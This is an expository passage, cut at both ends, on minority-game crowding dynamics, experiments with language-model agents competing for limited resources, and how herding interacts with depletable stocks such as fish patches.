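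Crowding is already severe long before that. In the Wright–Fisher model, the average of $y(1-y)$ shrinks by a factor of $1-1/N$ each round. Starting from an even split, the expected relative volatility after $t$ rounds is therefore

$$N\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac1N\right)^t\right],$$

which is close to $t$ as long as $t$ is much smaller than $N$. With 600 agents it is about 10 after 10 rounds, 92 after 100 and 379 after 600. A test that stops after ten rounds would find a system ten times as volatile as chance and give no hint that it was on its way to 600. How much this matters depends on the length of a round. Ten thousand programs that choose a server every second would reach the full swing in about four hours, while 10,000 commuters who choose a road once a day would need 38 years.

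### What the swing depends on

The swings keep their full size only because every agent reacts in every round. Suppose a share $r$ of the agents reacts and the rest repeat their last choice. The expected share on A is then $(1-r)x_t+r(1-x_t)$, so the deviation from an even split is multiplied, on average, by $1-2r$ each round. At $r=1$ the multiplier is $-1$. At $r=0.9$ it is $-0.8$, so a swing loses a fifth of its size every round, and at $r=0.5$ an imbalance disappears, on average, in one round. Pinned agents, whose choices a designer holds fixed, also damp the swings. Dispatchers that all act on the same out-of-date load report produce similar swings.

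Whether the population swings also depends on which agents see each other. Zhang and colleagues found the full swing both when every agent saw every other and on a scale-free network, in which a few agents have very many neighbours, though the figure of $1.4N$ rounds applies only to the first case. A chessboard network, in which each agent sees only the squares that share an edge with its own, can prevent the swing. Those squares are all of the other colour, so if every agent on black is on A and every agent on white is on B, each agent sees only the opposite choice and keeps its own, and the split stays even. The copying argument implies that, from a random start, the population is as likely to end in this state as in the full swing. Adding a few diagonal links would make the even split unstable, so a designer should not rely on it.

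### More than two resources

With two resources, a crowd that leaves one can only move to the other. *Emergence of grouping in multi-resource minority game dynamics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) models $N$ agents choosing among $k$ resources, each with room for $N/k$. An agent wins if its resource is not over capacity. In each round, with probability $p$, an agent copies a randomly chosen neighbour that won the last round, or picks any resource if no neighbour won. With probability $1-p$, it ignores its neighbours and either picks a resource at random (with probability $m$) or stays where it is.

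Unlike the agents in the Boolean game, these agents imitate. They respond only to whether a resource was over capacity, not to how crowded it was, so a resource one agent over its limit loses the same fraction of its users as one that is badly overloaded.

The main simulations put 10,000 agents on a square grid, each with four neighbours, and set $m=1$, so that no agent stays put out of habit. With five resources and $p=0.45$, the resources split into a group of two and a group of three without being assigned to groups. When one group was over capacity, the other was under it, and they switched every round.

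Arithmetic reproduces the pattern if every agent can see all the others. Of the 10,000 agents, 5,500 choose at random, which puts 1,100 on each resource. The other 4,500 copy winners, so they all go to the resources that had room last time. If the group of two had room, each of its resources gets another 2,250.

| Capacity 2,000 each | One round | Next round |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two resources | 3,350 | 1,100 |
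| Each of the three resources | 1,100 | 2,600 |

Attendance at each resource swings more in the smaller group, because agents that leave one group enter the other, and the smaller group spreads the same change over fewer resources. If the groups have $k_1$ and $k_2$ resources, the variance around capacity in the first group is $(k_2/k_1)^2$ times that in the second. Here the ratio is $9/4$, and Huang and colleagues found close agreement with it in the simulation. The figures in the table give variances of about 1,316,000 for the group of two and 585,000 for the group of three. These are roughly 820 and 370 times the variance of 1,600 that attendance at one of five resources would have if all agents chose independently.

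The groupings depend on how many agents copy. At $p=0$, attendance is random. With 16 resources, a grouping of eight and eight became stable first as $p$ rose, then seven and nine, and so on to four and twelve. Above roughly $p=0.8$, the groupings disappeared in reverse order. With five resources and $p=1$, the population never stopped switching between two arrangements.

Huang and colleagues explain the order in which the groupings appear with a stability condition. Let $\alpha=(1-p)(1-m)$ be the share of agents that simply stay where they are. The two groups can change places every round only if

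$$k_1>\frac{k\,\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

This can't be the whole explanation, because in the simulations $m=1$, so $\alpha=0$ and every grouping meets the condition at any $p$ above zero. Chance probably accounts for the rest. With 16 resources, capacity is 625 and attendance varies randomly by about 25. At $p=0.2$, an overloaded resource in an eight-and-eight grouping has 750 agents, 125 above capacity. In a four-and-twelve grouping, each of the twelve has only about 667 when overloaded, so in many rounds at least one of them drops below 625 by chance, wins instead of losing, and changes groups. A larger $p$ widens the gap between attendance at overloaded resources and capacity. By the same reasoning, lopsided groupings should persist at lower values of $p$ in bigger populations, where random variation is smaller relative to capacity.

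Huang and colleagues also looked for grouping in a real market, using the prices of 27 steel companies' shares in Shanghai between 2007 and 2010. After subtracting the average return of all 27 each day, they found one group of 15 and another of 12. Returns were mostly positively correlated within a group and negatively correlated between groups. This is weak evidence, though they call it unequivocal. Subtracting the average forces the 27 remainders to add up to zero every day, which makes some negative correlations unavoidable. Any lasting difference between companies, such as size, could also produce two groups, and the correlations do not show whether investors were swinging between them.

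### Cycles of three rounds

The crowd can take more than two rounds to return to a resource. If many agents stay where they are, the resource can still be over capacity one round after the crowd starts to leave. Huang and colleagues give an example with 16 resources, $p=0.25$ and $m=0.2$, in which 60 percent of agents stay. The smaller group would need more than six resources to meet the stability condition, but it has three.

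With 10,000 agents who all see one another, the same equations give a three-round cycle at each of the three resources. Attendance starts at 1,297, about twice the capacity of 625. In the next round, 60 percent of those agents stay and 94 others arrive by random choice, which makes 872, still too many. The same process then lowers attendance to 617. The three resources now have room, so every agent who copies winners goes to them, and attendance at each returns to 1,297. Each resource is overloaded in two rounds out of three. The cycle is a calculated result and looks fragile at this size, because 617 is only eight agents below capacity, a smaller margin than ordinary random variation.

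A different three-round cycle did appear in a simulation in which every agent saw all the others. It had 16 resources in groups of five, five and six, with $p=0.88$ and $m=1$. Two groups have room in each round, and because agents copy individual winners, the fuller of the two attracts more agents. If the three groups are treated as equal in size, the rule implies that attendance at each resource goes from 75 to about 360, then to about 1,440, and back to 75. A resource with 360 winners draws almost five times as many copiers as one with 75, which pushes it to 2.3 times its capacity.

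Of these patterns, this one is closest to the feared sequence in which a crowd overloads one small set of resources after another. But each resource has two rounds below capacity after every overload, compared with only one in the first cycle. For a resource that needs time to recover, the extra round could matter more than the size of the crowd.

### When resources are unequal

Equal resources are the worst case for the Boolean game. In their 2015 paper, Zhang and colleagues extended the rule to resources of different capacity by letting agents favour the larger one. Suppose A has room for twice as many agents as B. An agent whose randomly picked neighbour was on B goes to A. If the neighbour was on A, the agent goes to B only half the time. The expected share on A is then

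$$x_{t+1}=(1-x_t)+\tfrac12x_t=1-\tfrac12x_t,$$

which balances at $x=\tfrac23$, exactly A's share of total capacity. A deviation from two thirds changes sign each round but also halves. The swings therefore die out, and the variance settles at about 1.33 times what independent choices with the right odds would give. For a capacity ratio of $c$ to 1, the same rule multiplies the deviation by $-1/c$, so only equal resources let a swing continue at full strength. The agents must know the ratio, though. If they use the rule for equal resources, they will on average overload B.

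A herd may even help agents that don't know the ratio between two resources, or can't act on it. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Herd behavior in a complex adaptive system*, tested the common belief that herds always upset the balance. They ran computer-aided experiments in which people competed for two resources, sometimes with a herd present, and added simulations and a theoretical analysis. When the resources were unequal enough, a herd of typical size helped the population reach balance. A herd's effect changes from harmful to helpful at a particular ratio between the two resources, called the critical point.

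The strategies of the standard minority game offer one way to see how this could work. Take 120 agents with two random strategies each, one resource with room for 100 and another with room for 20. After any given history, a quarter of the agents hold two strategies that both choose the small resource, and they go there however often it disappoints them. At most 90 agents can use the large resource, so the small one gets at least 30. Now replace some of the agents with imitators, who go wherever most of the others go. If all the other agents who can choose the large resource do so, the result is:

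| Imitators among the 120 | On the large resource (room for 100) | On the small resource (room for 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 30 |
| 40 | 100 | 20 |
| 80 | 110 | 10 |

Forty imitators balance the load perfectly, while 80 overshoot the balance by as much as zero imitators fall short of it. If the two resources were equal, with room for 60 agents each, the same 40 imitators would overload one of them. They would all join whichever resource held at least 40 of the other 80 agents, bringing its total to 80 or more.

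In this illustration, agents with two strategies each can manage any ratio up to 3 to 1 on their own, so a herd can start to help only above that ratio. With three strategies each, only an eighth of the agents would be stuck on the small resource, and the threshold would rise to 7 to 1. The critical ratio depends on how flexible the agents are, so a designer would have to measure it for the population in question rather than borrow it from an experiment with other agents.

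Ecologists call the underlying error undermatching, which means that foragers are spread more evenly than the food. Both fish and people have undermatched in experiments. A herd corrects this error only if it moves to the larger resource and stays there. A herd that moves every round, like the crowds in the Boolean game, would overload the smaller resource far more than undermatching does.

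## Testing whether language-model agents crowd

Researchers who write the agents' rules can calculate when the agents will crowd. With language-model agents, they have to give a group access to a limited resource and count how many agents use it.

Chong and colleagues tested a stronger and a weaker model in the minority game. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) compared larger and smaller models in a miniature bar problem. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) attached learning rules to models small enough to run on a phone. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed agents on a map with a bar in the middle and let them talk.

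| Study | Models | Agents | Capacity | Length | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chong and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro (low reasoning effort), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 11 | The smaller side wins | 100 rounds, first 50 discarded; 1 to 3 runs per setting | Fair coins and two calculated benchmarks |
| Mori and Johnson | Larger: GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Smaller: GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | 30 to 100 rounds; 43 runs in all | Coins with odds $C/N$ |
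| Johnson | Six models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, 124 to 410 million parameters | 7 | 1 to 6 | 500 rounds, first 50 discarded; 20 runs per setting | Coins with odds $C/N$ |
| Takata and colleagues | GPT-4o | 20 | Comfortable below 12 | 1,000 steps; 10 runs | The same map with a library |

All of these groups are small, so mild crowding here could be severe in a system with thousands of agents.

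### When a stronger model loses its edge

In Chong and colleagues' game, each of the eleven agents gained a point for being in the minority and lost one for being in the majority. Some ran the stronger model ("strong agents") and the rest ran the weaker one. The stronger model's edge is its average payoff per round minus the weaker model's.

Suppose that after a certain history the weak agents lean slightly towards side A, so that each picks A with probability $\tfrac12+\epsilon$. The strong agents detect the lean, and each goes to B with probability $q$. If A counts as $+1$ in the net vote, a weak agent adds $2\epsilon$ on average, and a strong agent subtracts $2q-1$. If strong agents make up a share $f$ of the population, the expected net vote per agent is

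$$2\epsilon(1-f)-(2q-1)f .$$

As long as this is positive, most agents are on A and the strong agents win on B. It reaches zero at the threshold share

$$f^*=\frac{2\epsilon}{2\epsilon+2q-1}.$$

Above that share, the strong agents themselves make B the crowded side, and the more reliably they choose it, the more often they lose.

Chong and colleagues estimated $\epsilon$ from groups of weak agents and $q$ from groups with a single strong agent, by measuring how consistently choices leaned one way after the same history. They found $\epsilon=0.039$ and $q=0.737$, so

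$$f^*=\frac{0.078}{0.078+0.474}\approx0.14 .$$

That is about one and a half of the eleven agents. One strong agent should come out ahead, but a second should eliminate the advantage.

When there are more strong agents, they lose together if each keeps following the same rule, but they would keep a positive edge if they could divide themselves between the two sides. The table compares the measured edge with both cases and with a third, in which the strong agents share a rule unrelated to the weak agents' lean. Chong and colleagues calculated all three cases for eleven agents from the same $\epsilon$ and $q$.

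| Strong agents | Measured edge | All oppose the lean | They divide between the sides | Shared rule ignores the lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.28 |

The strong agents did not split between the sides. In groups of six strong and five weak agents, the strong agents lost 0.46 points each per round and the weak agents lost 0.13. Eleven agents flipping coins would lose about 0.25 each, because on average only 4.1 of them win. All-weak groups lost 0.26 per agent, about the same as chance, and all-strong groups lost 0.40.

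The derivation also explains why copies of the stronger model are correlated. If two agents each follow a shared lean with probability $q$ and are otherwise independent, their choices have a correlation of $(2q-1)^2$. For $q=0.737$ that is 0.22, close to the measured 0.22 to 0.25. The weak agents' correlation was between 0 and 0.02. Copies of a model that answers more consistently therefore crowd more, whether or not its answers are good.

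The last column of the table shows that the reversal doesn't require the stronger model to be clever. Six of the eleven agents form a majority, so they would lose every round if they always chose the same side. Any shared habit, such as always repeating the last winning side, would cause this. Chong and colleagues found only weak evidence that the strong agents were anticipating the crowd. The strong agents chose against the weak agents' lean 54 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a rule that opposes the lean and 50 percent for an unrelated rule. The lone strong agent's edge of 0.11 is smaller than its standard error of 0.13.

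The experiment used one pair of models and one prompt. The result for six strong agents comes from two runs, with edges of −0.25 and −0.41. No group had four or five strong agents, so the reversal could begin anywhere between three and six. The measured threshold of 0.13 is close to the predicted 0.14, but this is a weak test because the prediction ranged from 0.07 to 0.25 in simulations of experiments this small. For very large populations, the calculated edge flips suddenly at the threshold, from +0.55 to −0.55, but eleven agents are too few to show whether that happens.

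### How much randomness the copies would need

Strong agents could break up their own crowd by ignoring their reasoning some of the time. Suppose each one flips a fair coin with probability $r$ and otherwise chooses as before. Its average contribution to the net vote shrinks from $2q-1$ to $(1-r)(2q-1)$. The two groups then balance when

$$r^*(f)=1-\frac{2\epsilon(1-f)}{(2q-1)f},$$

and the strong agents win on average only if they randomise more often than this. The table applies the formula to the estimates above, for a very large population. The last column is the most that a strong agent can earn per round while randomising just enough.

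| Share of strong agents | Share of choices to replace with coin flips | Payoff left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 11 | 26% | 0.35 |
| 3 in 11 | 56% | 0.21 |
| 6 in 11 | 86% | 0.07 |
| 9 in 10 | 98% | 0.01 |

As more agents adopt the same model, they must make more of their choices at random to avoid losing, so no fixed rate of random choice works for long. If agents flip a coin for half of all choices, the adoption level above which the strong agents lose rises from 0.14 to 0.25. An agent would also have to know how many others run its model, which Chong and colleagues' agents did not. When nearly everyone runs the same model, its copies can avoid losing only by ignoring almost all of its output.

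Chong and colleagues tested a looser version of this idea. In a second set of runs, they gave every agent a private random number between 0 and 1 each round, which it could use or ignore. This lowered the correlation among strong agents from 0.24 to 0.01 in groups with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 in groups with six, but left it at 0.21 in groups with three. It did not restore the edge, which was −0.04, −0.04, +0.03 and −0.24 for one, two, three and six strong agents. The lone strong agent lost its earlier small advantage.

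The outcome looks better to someone running the resource. With six strong agents, relative volatility fell from 1.60 to 1.06, almost to the level of chance. That figure comes from a single run, so it is little more than a reason to repeat the experiment with more runs.

The agents mostly did not use the number to randomise their choices. Chong and colleagues checked how often choices matched the obvious rule, "pick A if the number is below one half". The strong agents matched it 58 percent of the time and the weak agents 52 percent. An agent that ignores the number still matches half the time, so about 16 percent of the strong agents' choices and 4 percent of the weak agents' choices followed the rule. Yet the weak agents mentioned the number in 88 percent of their written reasons. Tests of whether agents randomise should therefore examine their choices, because their explanations are a poor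 guide. Results also differ between models. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found that distinct private numbers did spread the requests of two other models across two servers.

### Asking too often and moving together

Mori and Johnson told each agent the number of players $N$ and the number the resource could serve $C$, and showed it the attendance of the last five to ten rounds. An agent scored a point if it went and there was room, or if it stayed home and the resource was overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point. With four agents and room for two, groups of larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8 percent. Four agents who each went independently with probability $C/N=\tfrac12$ would overload it in 31.25 percent of rounds.

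Those coin-flippers are a demanding baseline, because the scoring does not reward behaving like them. An agent that stays home when there was room loses a point, just like one that goes when there was none. Suppose each of the other three agents goes with probability $p$. Going wins if at most one of them goes, and staying home wins only if all three go. The two are equally good when

$$1-3p^2+2p^3=p^3,$$

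which gives $p\approx0.65$. Four agents who randomise at these equilibrium odds overload the resource in 57 percent of rounds. By that standard the smaller models did about as well as ideal players, and only the larger models did worse. Mori and Johnson's instructions were to maximise the score, so part of the overload comes from the scoring rule. A designer who wants agents to hold back shouldn't penalise them for it.

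The difference between larger and smaller models is also hard to interpret, because the 43 runs varied the number of agents, the capacity, the models, the method of adding randomness and the personality that the prompt assigned to each agent, often several at once. In groups of three larger models competing for one place, overload was 25 percent when every prompt said to be cautious and avoid crowds, 70 percent for contrarians, 81 percent for agents who expected recent attendance to continue, and 89 percent for optimists. That range of 64 points is much larger than the 19-point gap between larger and smaller models, so a different mix of personalities in the two sets of runs could produce the whole gap. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that they did not control for this mix.

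The overload figures also appear inconsistent. Mori and Johnson sorted all their agents into three behavioural types and classed 19 of the 20 larger-model agents from one set of four-agent runs as Aggressive. The 42 Aggressive agents took part in overloads in an average of 20.6 percent of rounds. But if capacity is two, an overload requires at least three of the four agents, so if 72.5 percent of rounds were overloaded, the average agent must have taken part in overloads in at least 54 percent of all rounds. The participation rates of the 20 agents would then sum to at least 10.9, while those of all 42 Aggressive agents sum to only 8.7. Either the 72.5 percent comes from other runs, or one of the figures is wrong.

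The overloads Mori and Johnson measured can be explained by the agents going too often, which is simpler than their own explanation that similar reasoning makes the agents move in step. From the correlations between agents' choices, they calculated an effective number of independent agents, which is 3 for three uncorrelated agents and 1 for three identical ones. Their four personality groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98, and a coin-flipping control group scored 2.80. Three independent agents who each go 80 percent of the time will overload a single place in 90 percent of rounds, about as often as the optimists did.

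This is a steady offset from capacity, unlike the correlated choices in Chong and colleagues' groups. Private random numbers would do little to correct it, but a prompt that tells agents to go less often might be enough. The cautious prompt came close to the calibrated coins, at 25 percent against 25.9 percent, but 58 percent of the agents with that prompt fell into a type whose members typically went more than 70 rounds without getting the resource.

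### Capacity as a share of the population

Johnson's agents are language models in a narrower sense, because they don't reason in words. In each round, a program gives the model the last ten demand figures as a string of digits. The model assigns a probability to each possible next digit, and the program adds up the probabilities of all figures no greater than capacity. The total, $L$, is that model's forecast of the chance that there will be room. Each agent also has a disposition $p$ between 0 and 1, and it requests the resource with probability

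$$pL+(1-p)(1-L).$$

An agent with $p=1$ follows the forecast, and one with $p=0$ does the opposite.

Johnson compared five populations: coin-flippers, identical models whose dispositions change with experience, mixed models that always follow their forecasts, mixed models that learn, and mixed models that learn and also form groups. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the coin-flippers caused the fewest overloads and the identical learners the most, with the other three in between. Above half, the mixed models that learned had almost no overloads, and the coin-flippers had more. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to agents, $C/N$, which a designer knows in advance, determines whether sophistication reduces or increases overloads.

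The coin-flipping agents had an advantage, though, because Johnson set their probability to exactly $C/N$, while the other agents never learned the capacity. The paper recommends identical cheap firmware for seven electric cars that share two charging stations, but the kind that did well was a coin flip with its probability set to 2/7. Identical models that learned from experience did worst.

A fairer comparison is with coin-flippers who know nothing and go half the time. The binomial distribution gives both overload rates for seven agents:

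| Capacity | Coins with odds $C/7$ | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Fair coins do worse than calibrated ones when capacity is three or less, and better when it is four or more. Johnson reports the same crossover, which occurs even without learning, diversity or a language model. When the resource had one place, Johnson's most elaborate population overloaded it in 91.5 percent of rounds, only slightly less often than fair coins.

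The design helps explain the resemblance. Johnson spaced the seven starting dispositions evenly between 0 and 1. If two agents have dispositions $p$ and $1-p$ and the same forecast $L$, the formula above makes their probabilities of going add up to 1. The seven agents therefore start with an expected demand of about 3.5, whatever the capacity or forecast. Learning could have changed that, but Johnson reports that in the most elaborate population, average demand stayed between three and four even when there was room for more.

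Low overload at high capacity then mostly means unused capacity. If the resource has six places, fair coins leave an average of 2.5 empty, while the calibrated coins leave 0.34. Leaving places empty to avoid overload may be worthwhile for hospital monitors that share a radio channel, but it is expensive for charging stations. The ratio $C/N$ is a useful warning when demand doesn't respond to capacity, but the quantity to measure is average demand divided by capacity. In Arthur's bar simulation, average attendance settled at capacity, so a low $C/N$ would not by itself have meant constant overload.

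A high win rate in this game does not mean that an agent often got the resource, because an agent that holds back wins whenever the resource is overloaded. Johnson reports that agents inclined to follow their forecasts won 84 percent of rounds when the resource had only one place. The resource was overloaded in 91.5 percent of rounds, so an agent that never asked for it would have won that often and received nothing.

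In Johnson's fifth population, whose title refers to *Lord of the Flies*, the program sorts agents into "tribes". It tracks each agent's loyalty to its group and moves a disloyal agent to the group whose dispositions are closest to its own. Seven agents usually ended up in groups of three, three and one. Since no group could contain everyone, the largest possible swings were smaller, as crowd-anticrowd theory would suggest. In a population of 15, grouping lowered overload by 11.9 points when capacity was 6 and raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 10. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups unprompted. Mori and Johnson also use the word "tribes", but for the three behavioural types that a statistical procedure found by pooling agents from separate runs, so many members of the same tribe never played each other.

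### Agents that talk and take time to move

Takata and colleagues gave their agents no goal. The simulation ran on a 50-by-50 grid with a 10-by-10 bar at its centre. The prompt mentioned the bar but not the size of the grid. Agents could move one square per step and exchange messages with others nearby. Those inside the bar learned whether it was comfortable or crowded, but no agent knew how many were inside.

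Most agents headed for the bar anyway. In all ten runs, attendance rose to the threshold of 12 and then settled slightly above it. Takata and colleagues give no random baseline for attendance, but we can estimate a rough one from the map. The bar covers 4 percent of the squares, so if the 20 agents wandered at random, fewer than one would be inside at a time on average. When the prompt described a library instead of a bar, the agents no longer gathered in groups before going in.

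Attendance did not swing from full to empty as it does in the Boolean game, probably in part for physical reasons. Leaving takes several steps, and agents in a crowded bar still chose "stay" 42 percent of the time, so they never all reacted at once.

The remaining problem was that the bar stayed slightly overcrowded. Agents who had been inside longest when it filled up were the least likely to leave. Talking may have added to this, because departures fell at about the time the agents started using shared hashtags such as "#positivity". But the fall began a few steps before the first hashtag, so the hashtags can't have started it.

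Agents outside the bar also stayed put 81 percent of the time when it was crowded, compared with 39 percent when it was not. Takata and colleagues interpret this as a sensible decision to wait. But agents outside received no report on crowding, and the bar filled up only after a while, when those still outside may have settled into conversation. The timing could explain the difference even if the agents didn't know the bar was crowded.

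### Whether stronger models crowd more

Chong and colleagues found correlated choices among copies of their stronger model and almost none among copies of the weaker one. Mori and Johnson's larger models overloaded the resource more often, though all the confounds described above apply to that result. Both results suggest that crowding gets worse as models improve.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models from several companies 64 trading scenarios with different prices, trends and analysts' opinions, and averaged five answers from each model to each scenario. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value, and measured how closely the remainders matched for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher scores on general ability tests matched more closely. The regression accounted for 48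 or 58 percent of the variation in how closely pairs matched, depending on the test. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference.

The finding is relevant to anyone who hopes to prevent crowding by buying models from several suppliers, but it has weaknesses. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are far from independent observations. Averaging five answers also removes random variation that would help keep agents apart in a capacity game. Agreement can also be useful in a market. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices followed true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. Prices went badly wrong only when every model received the same misleading commentary, which raised the error to between five and seven times that of random traders alone. A result about trading may not carry over to a choice between two equal roads,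 where there is no correct answer that everyone should agree on.

Other experiments point the opposite way. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of each of 13 models play single rounds against each other without communicating, after telling them that they faced the same model. In the test closest to the minority game, both players gain by choosing different actions. On a scale where 0 is the equilibrium result, 1 the best possible and −1 the worst, several open-weight models scored below −0.5 because their copies usually chose the same action. The two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, beat the equilibrium in almost every test. Among the open-weight models, size did not predict success.

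GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in that game, which is too high for two copies in identical situations, because copies drawing at random from the same odds would sometimes collide. The two copies must have seen something different, probably the payoff table from opposite sides, and used it to take different roles. Agents crowding a server have little chance to do this unless someone gives them distinct roles. The result also may not extend beyond pairs. Sinishaw and colleagues' team games, with four to six agents each, included only open-weight models. When sharing a congested resource, most of those models fell below the equilibrium with two actions, and even the two best did with three.

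Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models to name any city, colour or month, among other things, with a reward only if another copy of the model gave a different answer. Copies agreed 27 percent of the time on average, against 4 percent for people. With no reward for differing, the models' average was 58 percent, so they did respond to the incentive. With the reward, Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer in 93 percent of pairings, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did so in 11 to 14 percent. Copies have far more room to differ when naming a city than when choosing between two roads, where even perfect randomisers agree half the time.

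These results may be compatible. A more capable model tends to give more consistent answers, and consistency alone makes its copies move together, as the formula $(2q-1)^2$ shows. A capable model that is told matching answers lose can also work out that it should avoid the obvious choice. In the minority game, the models were told that the smaller side wins, but not that the other players were copies. That omission may not matter much, since telling Ballestero and colleagues' models that they faced an identical copy changed their written reasoning but hardly changed their answers.

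The same model can also crowd or spread out depending on a single sentence in the prompt. In one experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), a shared warning about other drivers put about 96 percent of 50 agents on the same road. A ranking of models by how much they crowd would therefore hold only for the prompts used to produce it.

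Chong and colleagues' data don't show whether their strong agents lost because they were strong or because they were copies of the same model. Putting a model of middling ability in six of the eleven seats would separate the two explanations. If its copies lose as badly, the losses depend on how many agents share a model, and a designer gains nothing by choosing a weaker model.

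## Checking whether a crowd can exhaust one resource after another

Every crowd described so far did its damage within a single round. A crowd can bring down a whole system only if some of that damage carries over into the next round.

### Where the claim of collapse comes from

Zhang and colleagues (2015) warn in two sentences of their introduction that crowds could use up one set of resources after another. They cite twelve papers on crowding but none for this warning. In the abstract of *Artificial intelligence meets minority game*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2018) describe the same sequence and add that the collapse could come "in short time". The two papers share two authors, so the second is not independent support for the first.

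The 2018 model, whose agents learn from their own wins and losses, and the 2015 simulations both keep capacity constant. The failures in the 2018 model are bursts of uneven attendance, after which the agents drift back towards an even split. Neither model can therefore show depletion, a lasting fall in what a resource can supply caused by its use, or collapse, in which all or nearly all resources have failed and do not recover by themselves.

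Some minority games vary capacity. Savit and colleagues set it above or below demand, but each supplier offered the same amount every round. *Adaptive Boolean Networks and Minority Games with Time-Dependent Capacities* (Galstyan and Lerman, 2002) lets it change during play. In one run with 1,000 agents, the capacity of one side rose and fell between 40 and 60 percent of the population every 500 rounds. Agents watched the choices of a few others and were never told the capacity. When each watched two others, attendance followed capacity more closely than if every agent had known it and chosen at random with odds matched to it. But capacity followed a timetable that the agents' choices could not affect, so the model represents outside changes in supply rather than depletion by the crowd.

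Galstyan and Lerman found that the longer their game ran, the more slowly agents responded when capacity changed. A strategy that had worked for a long time built up a large lead in points, so it had to fail many times before its owner dropped it. If the resource had been wearing out, the crowd would have kept using it during this delay. Capping the scores removed the delay.

### What depletion requires

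A crowd can exhaust one resource after another only if four conditions hold. Use must deplete a stock, such as fish or groundwater, and not just occupy a place that is free again next round. Regrowth must weaken as the stock falls, so that a damaged resource recovers slowly or not at all. Users must go where the yield is good, because otherwise the damage ends with the first resource. And the crowd must stay at each resource long enough to do this lasting damage.

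The usual formula for regrowth is logistic. A stock $S$ that can grow to at most $K$ gains $rS(1-S/K)$ per round, where $r$ is the growth rate. Growth is slow when few fish are left to breed and when the stock is close to $K$. It is fastest when the stock is half of $K$, as *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) notes.

Suppose there are five patches, each holding 100 units, and users who together take 40 units a round. After each harvest, a patch with $S$ units left regrows by

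$$0.4\,S\left(1-\frac{S}{100}\right).$$

A patch regrows at most 10 units a round, when $S=50$, so five patches can supply up to 50 units a round, which is enough for a demand of 40. If demand were 55, the patches would fail however evenly the users spread out, so the failure would not depend on herding.

| How users take the 40 units | Highest stock of a patch, once settled | Lowest stock | Total harvest, rounds 1–15 | Harvest per round after that |
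|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from every patch | 80 | 72 | 600 | 40 |
| All from one patch, moving on every round | 90 | 50 | 600 | 40 |
| All from one patch, moving on every second round | 93 | 23 | 600 | 40 |
| All from one patch, moving on when it is empty | 0 | 0 | 590 | 0 |

A crowd that moves to a different patch every round takes 40 units from a patch and then leaves it alone for four rounds. The patch recovers to about 90, and the users get as much as if they had spread out perfectly. A crowd that stays takes 40 units, which leaves 60, and the patch regrows to 69.6. The crowd takes another 40, and the patch regrows from 29.6 to 37.9. In the third round the crowd takes everything, and an empty patch cannot regrow. The crowd then empties the other four patches at the same pace, so all five are gone after fifteen rounds.

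Both kinds of crowd put every user on the same patch in every round, so they are equally volatile while they last. The outcome depends on how long the crowd stays compared with how fast the patch recovers. In some cases, a crowd that stays for two rounds can go on forever, while one that stays for three destroys everything. The Boolean game's full swing, in which everyone changes sides every round, is close to the harmless pattern. The more dangerous crowds are slow ones, such as an information cascade that never ends, or the language-model agents in Takata and colleagues' bar, who were less likely to leave the longer they had been inside.

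In the case that ends in collapse, users get little warning from their harvests. They get all they want in two of every three rounds and nearly all of it in the third. After fifteen rounds they have taken 590 units, less than 2 percent below what they would have taken by spreading out, and in the next round they get nothing. Users who could see the stocks would move in time, because after one round the crowded patch holds 70 units and the untouched ones hold 100, but users who judge only by their own catch would stay.

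Spreading users out may also come too late. A patch that has fallen below about 36 units will run out even if use is spread evenly, because its share of 8 units a round exceeds its regrowth.

A small reserve makes the outcome milder than collapse. If one unit in every patch is out of the users' reach, no patch dies, but a crowd that strips each in turn harvests only about 4 units a round after some twenty rounds, a tenth of what it wants. If the users then stopped, the patches would be back at 90 in about eighteen rounds.

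### Imitation and extinction in a model of fishing boats

Moran, Fosset and colleagues (2020), in *From Ants to Fishing Vessels*, combined herding with resources that can be depleted. They tracked 108 trawlers based in Ancona and 118 based in Pescara, two Italian ports about 150 kilometres apart, from late 2012 to the end of 2016. Boats mostly fished near their home port, but sometimes a large part of a fleet moved together to the other port's waters. Traces of these excursions lasted roughly 11 days in Ancona's data and 33 in Pescara's.

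In their model, boats choose between two fishing zones. A boat changes zones either by copying a randomly chosen boat from its own port or on its own initiative, which becomes more likely as the fish run out. The fish stock $m$ in a zone, as a share of its maximum, changes according to

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=m\left[\nu(1-m)-\beta n\right],$$

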